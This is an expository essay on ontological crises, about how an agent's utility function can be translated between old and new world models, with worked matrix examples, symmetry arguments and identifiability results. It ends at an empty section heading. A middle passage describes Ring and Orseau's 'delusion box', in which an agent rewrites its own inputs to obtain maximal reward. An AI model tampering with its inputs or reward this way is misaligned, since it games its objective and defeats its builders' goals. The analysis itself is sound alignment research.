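# Ambiguous, degenerate and missing translations of a utility function between world models

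## World models, utility functions and maps between them

An agent that pursues a goal needs a model of the world to predict the effects of its actions and to give the goal meaning. If the agent later adopts a different model, the words or symbols that express its goal may no longer refer to anything. This is called an *ontological crisis*, where "ontology" means the states and objects that exist according to a world model. One proposed remedy is to find a mathematical map between the two models and use it to translate the goal. It remains an open question whether such a map settles what the old goal means.

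De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, introduces the problem with an agent whose world model is based on classical physics. The agent has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which in its model depends on how atoms move. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and which may not refer to them at all. Even if the agent now predicts every thermometer reading in the region more accurately, it cannot rank two quantum states, because its utility function takes the movement of atoms as input and the new model does not provide that input.

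People face a similar problem. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes a devout Christian who drew most of her goals from the Bible and then loses her faith. She may well keep helping the poor, but she has to ground that goal in something else. But changes in physics seem to leave most human goals unaffected. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that this is because the things people value belong to high-level models, which contain objects such as tables and chairs, so a revolution in the theory of atoms and quarks doesn't affect them. Such a revolution can affect an artificial agent's goal if the goal refers directly to atoms.

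### A finite world model

De Blanc considers only models with finitely many states, so everything that follows only requires multiplying small matrices. At each time step the world is in one of *n* states, but the agent does not see which one. The agent takes one of *m* possible actions, the world moves to a next state, and the agent receives one of *s* possible observations. The next state and the observation may both be random, but the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the observation depends only on the state the world is in.

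For each action *x* the model therefore has an *n* × *n* transition matrix Tˣ, whose column for a given state lists the probability of each possible next state under that action. An *s* × *n* matrix A lists the probability of each observation in each state. These *m* + 1 matrices specify the model completely. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives nearly the same definition under its standard name, the partially observable Markov decision process. Levine also points out that the model need not match the world. A delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address has a valid world model in this sense, but it will deliver the pizza to the highway.

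A utility function U assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states. (Levine assigns numbers to whole histories of states, actions and observations, which is more general, but single states are enough here.) Since the agent does not see the state, it has to work with probabilities. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) calculates expected value by multiplying the utility of each possible sequence of hidden states by its probability, given everything the agent has done and observed, and adding up the products. The agent then chooses the actions with the highest expected value.

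### From new states to old ones

The goal's author expressed the goal in the old model, O₀, and the agent now believes the new model, O₁. A translation map, φ, takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀.

The map φ goes from new states to old ones, even though the agent is moving from the old model to the new. This is because U accepts only old states as input, and the agent now needs a value for each new state. φ turns a new state z into an old state, and U turns that old state into a number, so the translated utility is U∘φ, or U(φ(z)). If the map went from old states to new ones instead, some new states would receive no value wherever the new model has more states than the old, and a new state would receive two values if the map sent both a good old state and a bad one to it.

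De Blanc allows φ to be probabilistic. It may take a new state to a probability distribution over old states, in which case φ is a matrix with one column for each new state, and the translated utility of a new state is an average of old utilities. Suppose that in the old model a room is either Cold or Warm, with U(Cold) = 0 and U(Warm) = 1, and that the new model has three states for the same room. One possible map is this:

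| New state | Probability of Cold | Probability of Warm | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

State 2 gets a utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between state 2 for certain and a fair coin toss between states 1 and 3.

This average differs from the one in Hibbard's sum. Hibbard's probabilities express ignorance about which state the world is in, so once the agent learns the state, all the probability goes to that one. The 0.5 in the table remains even if the agent knows that the room is in state 2, because the old model has no state that matches it. The translation treats this missing match as a gamble between Cold and Warm. The definition of U doesn't require that, since the goal's author assigned numbers only to Cold and Warm.

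### Preserving dynamics and observations

So far, nothing distinguishes the map in the table from one that takes state 1 to Warm and state 3 to Cold. Both are functions of the right type, but they give the agent opposite goals. Agreement between the two models about what happens and what the agent observes is supposed to separate a translation from an arbitrary assignment.

Agreement about dynamics means that the order of two operations does not matter. Start from a new state. Either let the new model predict the result of an action and translate the result into old terms, or translate first and let the old model predict. The map preserves dynamics if both routes end at the same distribution over old states, for every starting state and every action. In matrices:

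φT₁ˣ = T₀ˣφ for every action *x*.

Agreement about observations means that a new state and its translation give the same probabilities for what the agent will observe:

A₁ = A₀φ.

A map that satisfies both equations is a prediction-preserving map.

The room needs dynamics before it can serve as a test. Suppose the agent can heat or vent the room and observes a status light. In the old model, heating changes Cold to Warm half the time and leaves Warm unchanged. In the new model, heating always moves state 1 to state 2, moves state 2 to state 3 half the time, and leaves state 3 unchanged. Venting is the mirror image of heating in both models. The light is green with probability 0.1 in Cold and 0.9 in Warm, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in states 1, 2 and 3.

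If we heat the room in state 2 and then translate, the new model gives an even chance of state 2 or state 3, which translates to Warm with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. If we translate first, state 2 becomes an even chance of Cold or Warm, and heating in the old model raises the probability of Warm to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The probability of a green light in state 2 also matches, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The two routes also match for the remaining states and the other action, so the map in the table preserves predictions exactly. The reversed map fails because it pairs state 1, where the light is rarely green, with Warm, where it is usually green.

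When the map is probabilistic, the two equations, even if they hold exactly, guarantee only that the models agree about each later observation on its own, for any fixed plan of action. The models can still disagree about how one observation bears on the next. Suppose the room is in state 2, and the agent sees a green light and then heats the room. In the new model, the chance of green at the next step is 0.7 whatever the light showed before, because the state was already definite. An agent that reasons in the old model from an even chance of Cold or Warm takes the green light as evidence for Warm, raises the probability of Warm to 0.9, and arrives at 0.86 for the next green. This discrepancy disappears if φ takes each new state to a single old state.

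Real pairs of models will seldom satisfy the equations exactly, and de Blanc's own criterion looks for the map that comes nearest to agreement.

All this relies on the simplifying assumption that both models have the same actions and observations. Comparing T₁ˣ with T₀ˣ requires *x* to be the same action in both, and comparing A₁ with A₀ requires the observations to be the same. De Blanc treats the agent's sensors and motors as fixed facts about its body and does not consider models that differ in them. Later work often assumes at least as much. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents can translate each other's concepts, supposing that both already assign the same probabilities to the same observable quantities.

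Translation is much harder when the two models don't share a boundary between agent and world. One agent may have to infer a quantity that the other reads directly from a sensor. The models may describe different agents in the same universe, or different universes. Before comparing states, one has to find one model's sensors and motors inside the other model, or find both models' sensors and motors inside a third, and there is no common stream of observations to check the result against.

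Matching can fail even with the boundary fixed, in three ways:

- Several maps may preserve predictions equally well and yet give different translated utilities, most simply when one of the models has an automorphism, a relabelling of its states that leaves its dynamics and observations unchanged.
- The map that matches best may be degenerate, which is to say that it erases the distinctions on which the goal depends, in the extreme case by giving every new state the same utility.
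- There may be no good map at all, because the new model has no counterpart for what the agent valued, as with a goal of finding a sister who turns out not to exist (Pärnpuu's example) or a concern for the happiness of ghosts, which comes from the essay *The Pointers Problem*.

### Goals on observations alone

A goal that refers only to sensor readings needs no translation if the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a universal agent, which tries to maximise the values that arrive on a reward channel and would do so under any physics. Levine describes a creature whose goal is a probability distribution over observations, with nearly all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C. The creature finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Its goal amounts to a utility function that adds up the logarithm of the probability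 the goal distribution gives each observation, without referring to hidden states. De Blanc's temperature agent could likewise aim at a thermometer reading, which would mean the same thing after the agent's model changed to quantum mechanics.

But an agent that wants a certain thermometer reading can get it by warming the thermometer. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, generalize this with a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before they reach it. Suppose an agent's reward is part of what it observes and is never more than 1. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to a working box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if it leaves such a box alone. If it uses the box, its expected average reward is at least *p*, since it can set its reward to 1 whenever the box is real. If it abstains, its expected average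 reward is at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if it would earn full reward in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds when *r* is one half.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent that seeks a goal stated in observations and for one that tries to predict its observations correctly. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it gains nothing from inputs that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them, and the results depend on the agent having explored enough to become confident that the box exists. Under that condition, the inequality is hard to avoid. It also does not depend on how the agent predicts, so a better world model would not solve the problem.

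Even if an agent doesn't cheat, a utility function on observations can miss much of what people care about, because much of it never reaches their senses. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of the happiness of people one will never meet. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation. A utility function on her observations could reward her for reading good news about malaria, which is a different goal from there being less malaria. De Blanc similarly rejects goals defined on percepts because an agent's builders care about the changes it makes in its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

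Hibbard addresses the delusion box by again defining the utility function on the states of a model, which the agent learns from its interactions. Rewriting the inputs then gains the agent nothing by itself, because its utility depends on what it believes is happening behind them. In two worked examples his agents have no reason to delude themselves, though he does not prove this for any broad class of agents. The designer cannot know in advance what the learned model will look like, so must supply specifications, such as descriptions or images of a person, for the agent to match against structures in the model once it has one. Hibbard accepts that they may match nothing, in which case the agent either fails or keeps searching its environment for something that fits.

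## The case that matching predictions fixes the map

If a goal has to refer to states behind the observations, translating it requires a map from the old model's states to the new model's. The most optimistic view is that the two models already determine this map. Both describe the same world and had to predict the same observations, so an agent that knows both can work out which parts correspond without asking anyone what the goal meant.

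De Blanc sets three requirements for the map φ. It must depend only on the structure of the two models, so renaming the states changes nothing. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one pairing of their states turns one model's matrices into the other's, φ must be such a pairing. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ must nearly be one. This last requirement matters most, since an agent has no reason to switch to a model that is isomorphic to its old one. De Blanc expects it to apply because both models resemble the same reality and so should resemble each other.

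### The matching criterion

When the models have different numbers of states, no exact pairing exists, so de Blanc looks for the map that behaves most like one. A pairing can be reversed, so he introduces a second map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not undo φ exactly, and adjusts the two maps together.

Each model should be able to simulate the other. If a state of the new model is translated into the old model, the old model predicts the result of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates that result back, the outcome should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and the two should still agree about observations.

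De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q* this is D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) log(*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)). It is zero if the two agree, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches zero for something that *p* allows. He applies it to each column of a matrix and adds up the results, counting the models' own matrices as the true ones. The best pair of maps minimises

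Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which makes the matrix dimensions clash. This version follows his description in words.)

An isomorphism scores zero, the lowest possible score. The return trip also gives some protection against a map that lumps all the new states together. Such a map leads to the same prediction from every starting state, which raises its score when the new model's predictions differ between those states.

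In the 2011 forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter objected that the paper gives no reason for using this measure, which is not symmetric. The asymmetry has some justification here, because the measure penalizes ruling out something that happens far more heavily than expecting something that doesn't. But other measures share this property, and where no map fits exactly, the choice of measure can affect which map is selected. Another commenter thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" because it involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

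### The corridor

De Blanc tried the criterion on a corridor that has four locations in a row in the old model. The agent can step left or right, stays where it is if it tries to step past an end, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should go to the new right end or, less plausibly, to the location next to it.

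He used a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and improves them in small steps. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, though a very different map may score better. The table gives φ from the best of ten runs. Its last two columns give the translated utility for de Blanc's goal and for the different goal of standing at the old third location.

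| New location | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old third location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end is preserved, because only old location 4 ever gives the right-end observation. New location 5 therefore adds −log p to the score, where p is the probability that φ sends it to old location 4. This term is zero when p = 1 and infinite when p = 0. The left end works the same way.

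The old third location was both third from the left and second from the right, but no location in the new corridor is both. An agent that wanted to stand there now goes to new location 4, second from the right, and gives new location 3, third from the left, a utility of 0.496. The agent ends up in the wrong place if the goal's author counted from the left, and neither model contains information about how the author counted.

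The map also simulates the middle of the corridor rather badly. De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is fair for the old locations, which each return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85. But new location 3 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, which is lower than its probability of ending up at either neighbour. If the agent steps right from there, the new model predicts location 4 with certainty, while the simulation through the old model gives location 4 a probability of 0.36 and location 5 a probability of 0.50.

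A defender of the view can reply that the corridor is a toy example with a very crude sensor. If the agent could also see a painting at the old third location, and saw the same painting at one of the five new ones, the observations would also determine how to map the middle of the corridor. A realistic world model predicts far more than three observations, and each further prediction that a map has to preserve can rule out rival maps. This reply seems right for anything that affects what the agent observes.

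### Maps that come with the new theory

An agent may not even need to search for φ. If it behaves like a scientist, it changes its model because of evidence, and almost any evidence that favours the new model also suggests how its states correspond to the old ones. Special relativity, for example, restricted relative velocities, which could previously take any value, to the range between −*c* and *c*, where *c* is the speed of light. It also replaced the old rule for combining velocities *u* and *v* in the same direction, *u* + *v*, with (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²). At everyday speeds the denominator is almost exactly 1 and the two rules nearly agree, so a physicist who accepts the theory already knows what an old velocity corresponds to.

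Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If this agent learns nuclear physics, common sense suggests it should take a carbon atom to be a nucleus with six protons. The page offers no formula that would produce this behaviour. One commenter suspects the difficulty comes from writing the goal directly into a hand-built model. If an agent instead learned from experience what a "programmer" is, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics, and would even help it learn the physics.

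The history of science is better evidence than these imagined agents. The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow from the other's laws together with "bridge laws" that connect the two vocabularies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains. Anderson, in *The Reduction of Theories*, gives Nagel's standard example, in which the temperature of thermodynamics reduces to the mean kinetic energy of particles. This bridge law is a translation map from the new model to the old, since it takes a state of many particles to a single temperature. An agent that wants a room at 20°C, and then learns about molecules, can apply its old utility function to that temperature.

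Nagel thought that bridge laws, unless they are trivial, are hypotheses that experiments can confirm or refute. If so, the agent tests the map along with the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains that later "New Wave" reductionists think scientists first notice similarities between two theories and then infer the bridge laws from them. De Blanc's program is closer to this second account. The two accounts disagree about whether the similarities or the bridge laws come first, but in both the evidence determines the map.

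Two standard objections to Nagel are weak here. The first is that real reductions are only approximate. For example, Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration, while in Newton's theory the acceleration varies with distance from the Earth's centre. De Blanc's criterion allows for this because it requires only the nearest match. The second is that temperature can consist of different things in different systems, so no single property is identical with it. The criterion allows for this too, because φ can map many kinds of new state to the same old one.

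Ulises Moulines raised a more serious worry about accounts of reduction that compare only mathematical structures. Two structures may match by chance, and then we learn nothing about the world from the match. The same worry applies to De Blanc's first requirement, that only structure may determine φ. Shared observations limit such coincidences, but they constrain the hidden states only indirectly. A bridge law that physicists have checked against thermometer readings in many kinds of experiment has better support than a pairing found by searching over matrices.

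The physicist and philosopher Heinz Post went further and argued that acceptable new theories always come with a map of this sort. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, writes Post's principle as S\* = T(L|Q), where S\* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L is the new theory, Q is a condition that restricts L to the old theory's domain (low speeds, for instance), and T is a translation. Post's favourite example was the periodic table, which kept its pattern when quantum mechanics replaced the underlying physics. He found one clear exception in three centuries, quantum mechanics itself, and blamed it on the theory's incompleteness. Hartmann finds a good deal of continuity in the historical record but doubts that any single principle captures it.

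The forum post *Egan's theorem* starts from a similar rule, that a new model must reproduce the old one wherever the old one worked. Its author wants to turn the rule into a theorem that tells us how to find the old model inside the new one. Wentworth and Lorell share this aim in their work on natural latents. One commenter replied that nothing guarantees a simple mapping between theories, since one can construct perverse programs for which no such mapping exists.

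### Why value should follow the map

Even a perfect bridge law doesn't determine what an agent should value. An agent could accept that heat is the disordered motion of particles and conclude that, since heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, warmth was never worth having. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues instead that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y by default inherits X's role in the utility function. Someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should still prefer them after learning what heat is.

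The page presents this as a normative principle. The statement "There is really no such thing as heat" includes a decision that only basic, irreducible heat could matter, although it sounds like a finding of physics. Physics doesn't support that decision, and it would be odd to expect the lowest level of the universe to match the categories people were born with.

Coherence can't settle the matter either, because an agent that no longer cares about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values the motion of particles as it once valued warmth. Arbital therefore asks people who have not yet decided whether it is sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. It also asks them to imagine having grown up knowing the true physics, without ever hearing that it was cause for despair. Such a person would probably value heat and see no problem with doing so.

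So evidence supplies the map, and the default principle gives a reason to carry the utility function across it. One can still doubt that U∘φ is the right way to do so, for instance because it gives the same value to all new states that φ maps to the same old state.

The default also has exceptions that prediction matching would not detect. Suppose people had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warmth good. The closest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity. Arbital's page suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory, and attaching that feeling to the motion of particles. To do this, the agent needs to know how it acquired its goal as well as how the two models correspond.

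### The assumption of uniqueness

These arguments support the existence of a good map. For the map to fix the goal, the best map must also be unique, or all the best maps must agree on everything the agent values. For an agent that maximises expected utility, agreement means exactly that if φ₁ and φ₂ fit equally well, then U∘φ₂ equals *a*(U∘φ₁) + *b* for some positive *a* and some *b*. Otherwise the two translations rank some gambles differently.

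De Blanc's result comes close to a counterexample. Swapping left and right throughout the corridor, including in the actions and observations, leaves both models unchanged, so the mirror image of his best map has exactly the same score. The choice between the two maps makes no difference for the goal at the right end. For the goal at the old third location, it changes the utility of new location 3 from 0.496 to 0.503. An agent offered either location 3 for certain or a fair coin toss between locations 1 and 4 takes the coin toss under one map and location 3 under the other. The difference is tiny and may come from a search that stopped short of the true minimum, but the criterion gives no reason to prefer either map.

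The disagreement is larger in the relativity example. In Newton's physics one number, velocity, gives the distance covered per unit of time, adds up when velocities combine, and equals momentum divided by mass. In relativity these are three different quantities. If a ship covers distance at 0.8*c*, measured from the ground, the quantity that still adds up, *c* times the "rapidity", is about 1.10*c*. Momentum divided by mass is about 1.33*c*, which is also the ground distance covered per unit of time on the ship's clock. For an airliner the three differ by less than one part in a trillion.

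Suppose a courier's utility was proportional to velocity. All three translations rank faster ships above slower ones. But given a choice between 0.8*c* for certain and an even chance of 0.5*c* or 0.95*c*, the courier takes the certain speed if the translation uses ground time, and the gamble if it uses either of the other two quantities. The argument is right that relativity comes with a map, but there are three such maps, and all of them are useful in physics.

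Discussions of the subject may make uniqueness look more common than it is, because, as the blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out, they typically use examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Even carbon is less obvious than it appears, because nuclear physics reveals carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Arbital compares asking whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, a question nobody would expect to answer by improving a model's predictions.

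Post's principle suggests that the assumption of uniqueness is safest under the condition Q, where tests had confirmed the old theory, because it implies agreement only there. The three velocities are practically the same under Q, so an agent that stays within those conditions can use any of the maps. But an agent that tries to maximise its utility may have good reason to leave them, as the courier does when a faster ship becomes available.

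## Symmetries that leave several equally good maps

The courier's three velocities give different translations only at speeds where the old theory had never been tested. But a symmetry can leave a goal ambiguous even if the new model agrees with the old one about everything. If the old model has an automorphism (a relabelling of its states that preserves its dynamics and observations), then applying it to the output of any map gives another map that fits exactly as well.

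### Why the scores are equal

Write the relabelling as a permutation matrix P. It is an automorphism if PT₀ˣ = T₀ˣP for every action *x* and A₀P = A₀. Take any pair of maps φ and φ⁻¹, and form a second pair, Pφ and φ⁻¹P⁻¹. The new forward map translates and then relabels, and the new return map undoes the relabelling before it translates back. De Blanc's score has four kinds of term, and none of them changes:

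- The old model's simulation of the new dynamics becomes φ⁻¹P⁻¹T₀ˣPφ. Since P commutes with T₀ˣ, this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ again.
- The old model's prediction of the new observations becomes A₀Pφ, which equals A₀φ.
- The new model's simulation of the old dynamics becomes P(φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)P⁻¹. The score compares it with T₀ˣ, which equals PT₀ˣP⁻¹. Both matrices now have their rows and columns in the same new order, so the divergences add up to the same total.
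- The new model's prediction of the old observations becomes A₁φ⁻¹P⁻¹. The score compares it with A₀, which equals A₀P⁻¹, and again only the order of the columns differs.

If φ has the best possible score, so does Pφ. Replacing Kullback-Leibler divergence with another measure would not help, because any measure that does not depend on the names of states gives both maps the same score.

De Blanc's first two requirements conflict here. A rule that depends only on structure cannot distinguish φ from Pφ, so it can return a single map only if Pφ = φ for every automorphism P. If the models are isomorphic, the map must be a one-to-one pairing, and relabelling a pairing by P changes it unless P is the identity. When there are other automorphisms, a rule must therefore return a set of maps, return a blurred map, or use information other than structure.

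### Counting the translations

If the new and old models are isomorphic, there are |G| isomorphisms that could serve as the translation, where G is the group of automorphisms of the old model. If φ and φ′ are both isomorphisms from the new model to the old one, then undoing φ and applying φ′ gives an automorphism *g* of the old model, so φ′ = *g*φ. Every isomorphism is therefore φ followed by some automorphism in G.

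Some of them may give the same translated utility. U∘*g*∘φ and U∘*h*∘φ agree on every new state exactly when *gh*⁻¹ leaves U unchanged. Let G_U be the set of automorphisms that leave U unchanged. Each translated utility then comes from |G_U| different isomorphisms, so

number of distinct translated utilities = |G| / |G_U|.

Distinct translations always disagree about some gamble. Two translations agree about all gambles only if one is *a* times the other plus *b*, with *a* positive. But an automorphism only rearranges the values of U, so both translations have the same highest and lowest values. Unless U is constant, that forces *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which makes the translations identical.

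Research on reinforcement learning often uses the word "automorphism" more narrowly. For example, *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) requires an automorphism to preserve the reward function too. Automorphisms of that kind all belong to G_U and are harmless here, because the problems come from automorphisms that preserve everything except the goal.

### Four rooms in a ring

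Suppose the old model has four identical rooms in a ring, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise, and the agent can step clockwise or stay. The new model has the same structure, but its rooms are called a, b, c and d. Wherever an automorphism sends room 1, it must send room 2 to the next room clockwise, and so on round the ring. The only automorphisms are therefore the four rotations, including the rotation by zero rooms. Reversing the ring is not an automorphism, since it would turn clockwise steps into anticlockwise ones.

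| Appearance of the rooms | Goal | Size of G | Size of G_U | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | Be in room 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All alike | Be in room 1 or room 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All alike | Be in room 1 or room 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Lamps in rooms 2 and 4 | Be in room 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lamp in room 3 | Be in room 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single lamp is enough to determine which map is correct, even though it isn't in the goal room, because room 1 is then the room two steps clockwise from the lamp.

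Without a lamp, averaging over the four maps leaves the agent indifferent between all its plans if the goal is room 1. Each new room gets a utility of 1 from one map and 0 from the other three, so the average is ¼ everywhere. If the goal is two opposite rooms, the average is ½ everywhere, and the agent is again indifferent. In general, averaging gives each state the mean utility of all the states that automorphisms can send it to.

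The averaged map still preserves predictions but erases the goal. De Blanc's score rules it out because the score also depends on the return trip from one model to the other and back. An agent that stays put should still be in the same room, but a simulation through the averaged maps gives each room a probability of ¼. This adds log 4 to the score for each combination of four rooms, two actions and two directions, or about 22 in total. Each rotation scores zero, so the score can't choose between them.

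### The agent's present state

An agent that changes its model usually has some idea of where it is. If it believes that it is in room 1 of the old model and room c of the new one, only the rotation that takes c to 1 fits both beliefs, so the goal again has a single translation. De Blanc's matrices leave this information out. One can add it by also requiring that the map satisfy φb₁ = b₀, where b₀ and b₁ are the agent's probability distributions over old and new states when it changes models.

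For isomorphic models, this condition removes every ambiguity that matters to an agent that maximises expected utility. If φ and *g*φ both satisfy it, then *g*b₀ = b₀, so *g* preserves the agent's beliefs as well as the dynamics and observations. Under any plan based on what the agent observes, every sequence of states is then as probable as its relabelling by *g*, so U and U∘*g* have the same expected value at every step.

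In the ring, an agent with no idea where it is has a ¼ chance of being in each room whatever it does, so it loses nothing by being indifferent between them. An agent that knows it is in room 1 does lose by averaging, since it could have stayed there.

This seems to me the best reply to the problem of exact symmetry, but it needs an agent that is already running.

De Blanc also imagines that, before turning the agent on, programmers translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. The agent has no present state at that point, so the models would need to include a starting distribution instead.

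### Mirror images and relabelled actions

Whether a mirror image counts as a symmetry depends on what one may relabel. De Blanc keeps actions and observations fixed, so an automorphism cannot exchange "step left" with "step right", or the observation at one end with the observation at the other. The only automorphism of his corridor is therefore the identity, because the observations identify both ends and the steps identify every position in between.

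The mirror image of his best map has the same score only because it reverses both corridors. Reversing only the old corridor would match the new left end to the old right end. These two ends look different, so the score would be infinite.

*Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) uses a wider definition of symmetry, which allows relabeling actions along with states. If one may relabel observations too, the corridor has two automorphisms, and the goal of standing at the right end has two translations, one at each end. An agent in the middle of a five-location corridor can't choose between them by knowing its present state, because the middle is its own mirror image.

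In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), the relabelling of actions can differ from state to state. Suppose each room in the ring has a red and a blue button. In room 1, the red button moves the agent clockwise and the blue one does nothing. In the other rooms, the buttons are swapped. With fixed actions, the wiring identifies room 1, but if the relabelling can vary by room, all four rotations are symmetries again. Letting it vary makes sense if the two models name their actions independently, but it discards information that could have identified the goal.

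### Gauge freedom

When a symmetry is continuous, a goal can have infinitely many translations. Electrical experiments depend only on differences in potential, so adding the same number of volts everywhere changes no prediction. Suppose the old model treats potential as an absolute quantity, and the goal is to keep a metal sphere at 100 volts. For every number *c* there is a map that shifts all potentials by *c*, and each map translates the goal differently. A goal of keeping two plates 100 volts apart has only one translation, because these shifts don't change the difference between the plates.

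The full theory of electromagnetism allows much more freedom. If we add the gradient of any smooth function of position and time to the magnetic vector potential, and subtract the function's rate of change over time from the electric potential, the electric and magnetic fields stay the same. Physicists call this gauge freedom, and they usually regard potentials related in this way as descriptions of the same physical state.

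They have a good reason, because the function can be zero until noon and vary afterwards. The morning's potentials therefore do not determine the afternoon's potentials, although the morning's fields and charges do determine the afternoon's fields. On this view, an agent with a goal about absolute potential was trying to control something that doesn't exist.

The ring is different because it has four separate rooms, not one room with four names. Matching predictions can't distinguish the two cases, because relabelling leaves every prediction unchanged in both. The criterion therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should merge the related states, as *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with symmetric states of a decision process, or keep them apart. The same question arises for quantum states.

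### Rotated factors

Many models explain their data with a few hidden factors, or latent variables. Such a model is identifiable if the data determine its factors, perhaps up to some harmless change. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that factor analysis is not identifiable, because rotated factors fit the data equally well. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, traces this to the fact that independent standard Gaussian variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

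If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are two such factors, then (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 explain the data just as well once the weights are adjusted. A goal of making *z*₁ large can become one of making *z*₁ cos θ + *z*₂ sin θ large, for any angle θ. At 90 degrees the new goal is unrelated to the original, and at 180 degrees it is the opposite. The average over all angles is zero, so averaging again makes the agent indifferent.

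The data determine the independent factors up to order, scale, sign and a constant shift if the factors combine linearly and without noise, there are as many observed variables as factors, and at most one factor is Gaussian. According to Forré, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that infinitely many sets of independent factors fit the same data when the mixing is nonlinear. Narrowing them down requires extra structure, such as the order of observations in time.

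In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) use time in this way. In their main theorem, the world has N independent Gaussian factors that change from *z* to ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is fresh noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. An unknown nonlinear process turns the factors into observations, such as images. The training method, LeJEPA, makes the representations of successive observations as similar as possible while requiring the representations as a whole to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

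From one step to the next, a linear function of the factors has a correlation of ρ, a quadratic component ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive representations less similar. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best representations are exactly those of the form Q*z*, where Q is any rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and that all of these do equally well. A representation can therefore contain the full state of the world while each of its variables mixes several physical factors, a problem that *DSReg* (2026) tries to solve.

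Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the rotated representation gives the same plans and costs as planning with the true factors, provided that the costs do not change under rotation, which is the continuous version of G_U = G. In their experiments the goal was an image. The encoder rotates the goal image along with everything else, so the image serves the same purpose as the lamp in the ring. A goal such as "make the first factor large" is not rotated with the representation, so it can refer to a different quantity there.

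Ambiguous coordinates need not make the translation ambiguous, however. An agent with two models trained on the same images can run both on one set of images and calculate the rotation between them. Actions can also reduce the ambiguity. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) add a term B*a* for the effect of an action *a*, and find that every Q still attains the minimum. But a true automorphism must leave the effect of each action unchanged, so QB = B. If the actions can push the state in every direction, only the identity satisfies this. In a linear model of this kind, the remaining rotations affect only factors that the agent can neither observe nor influence, even indirectly.

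### Evaluators who see less than the agent

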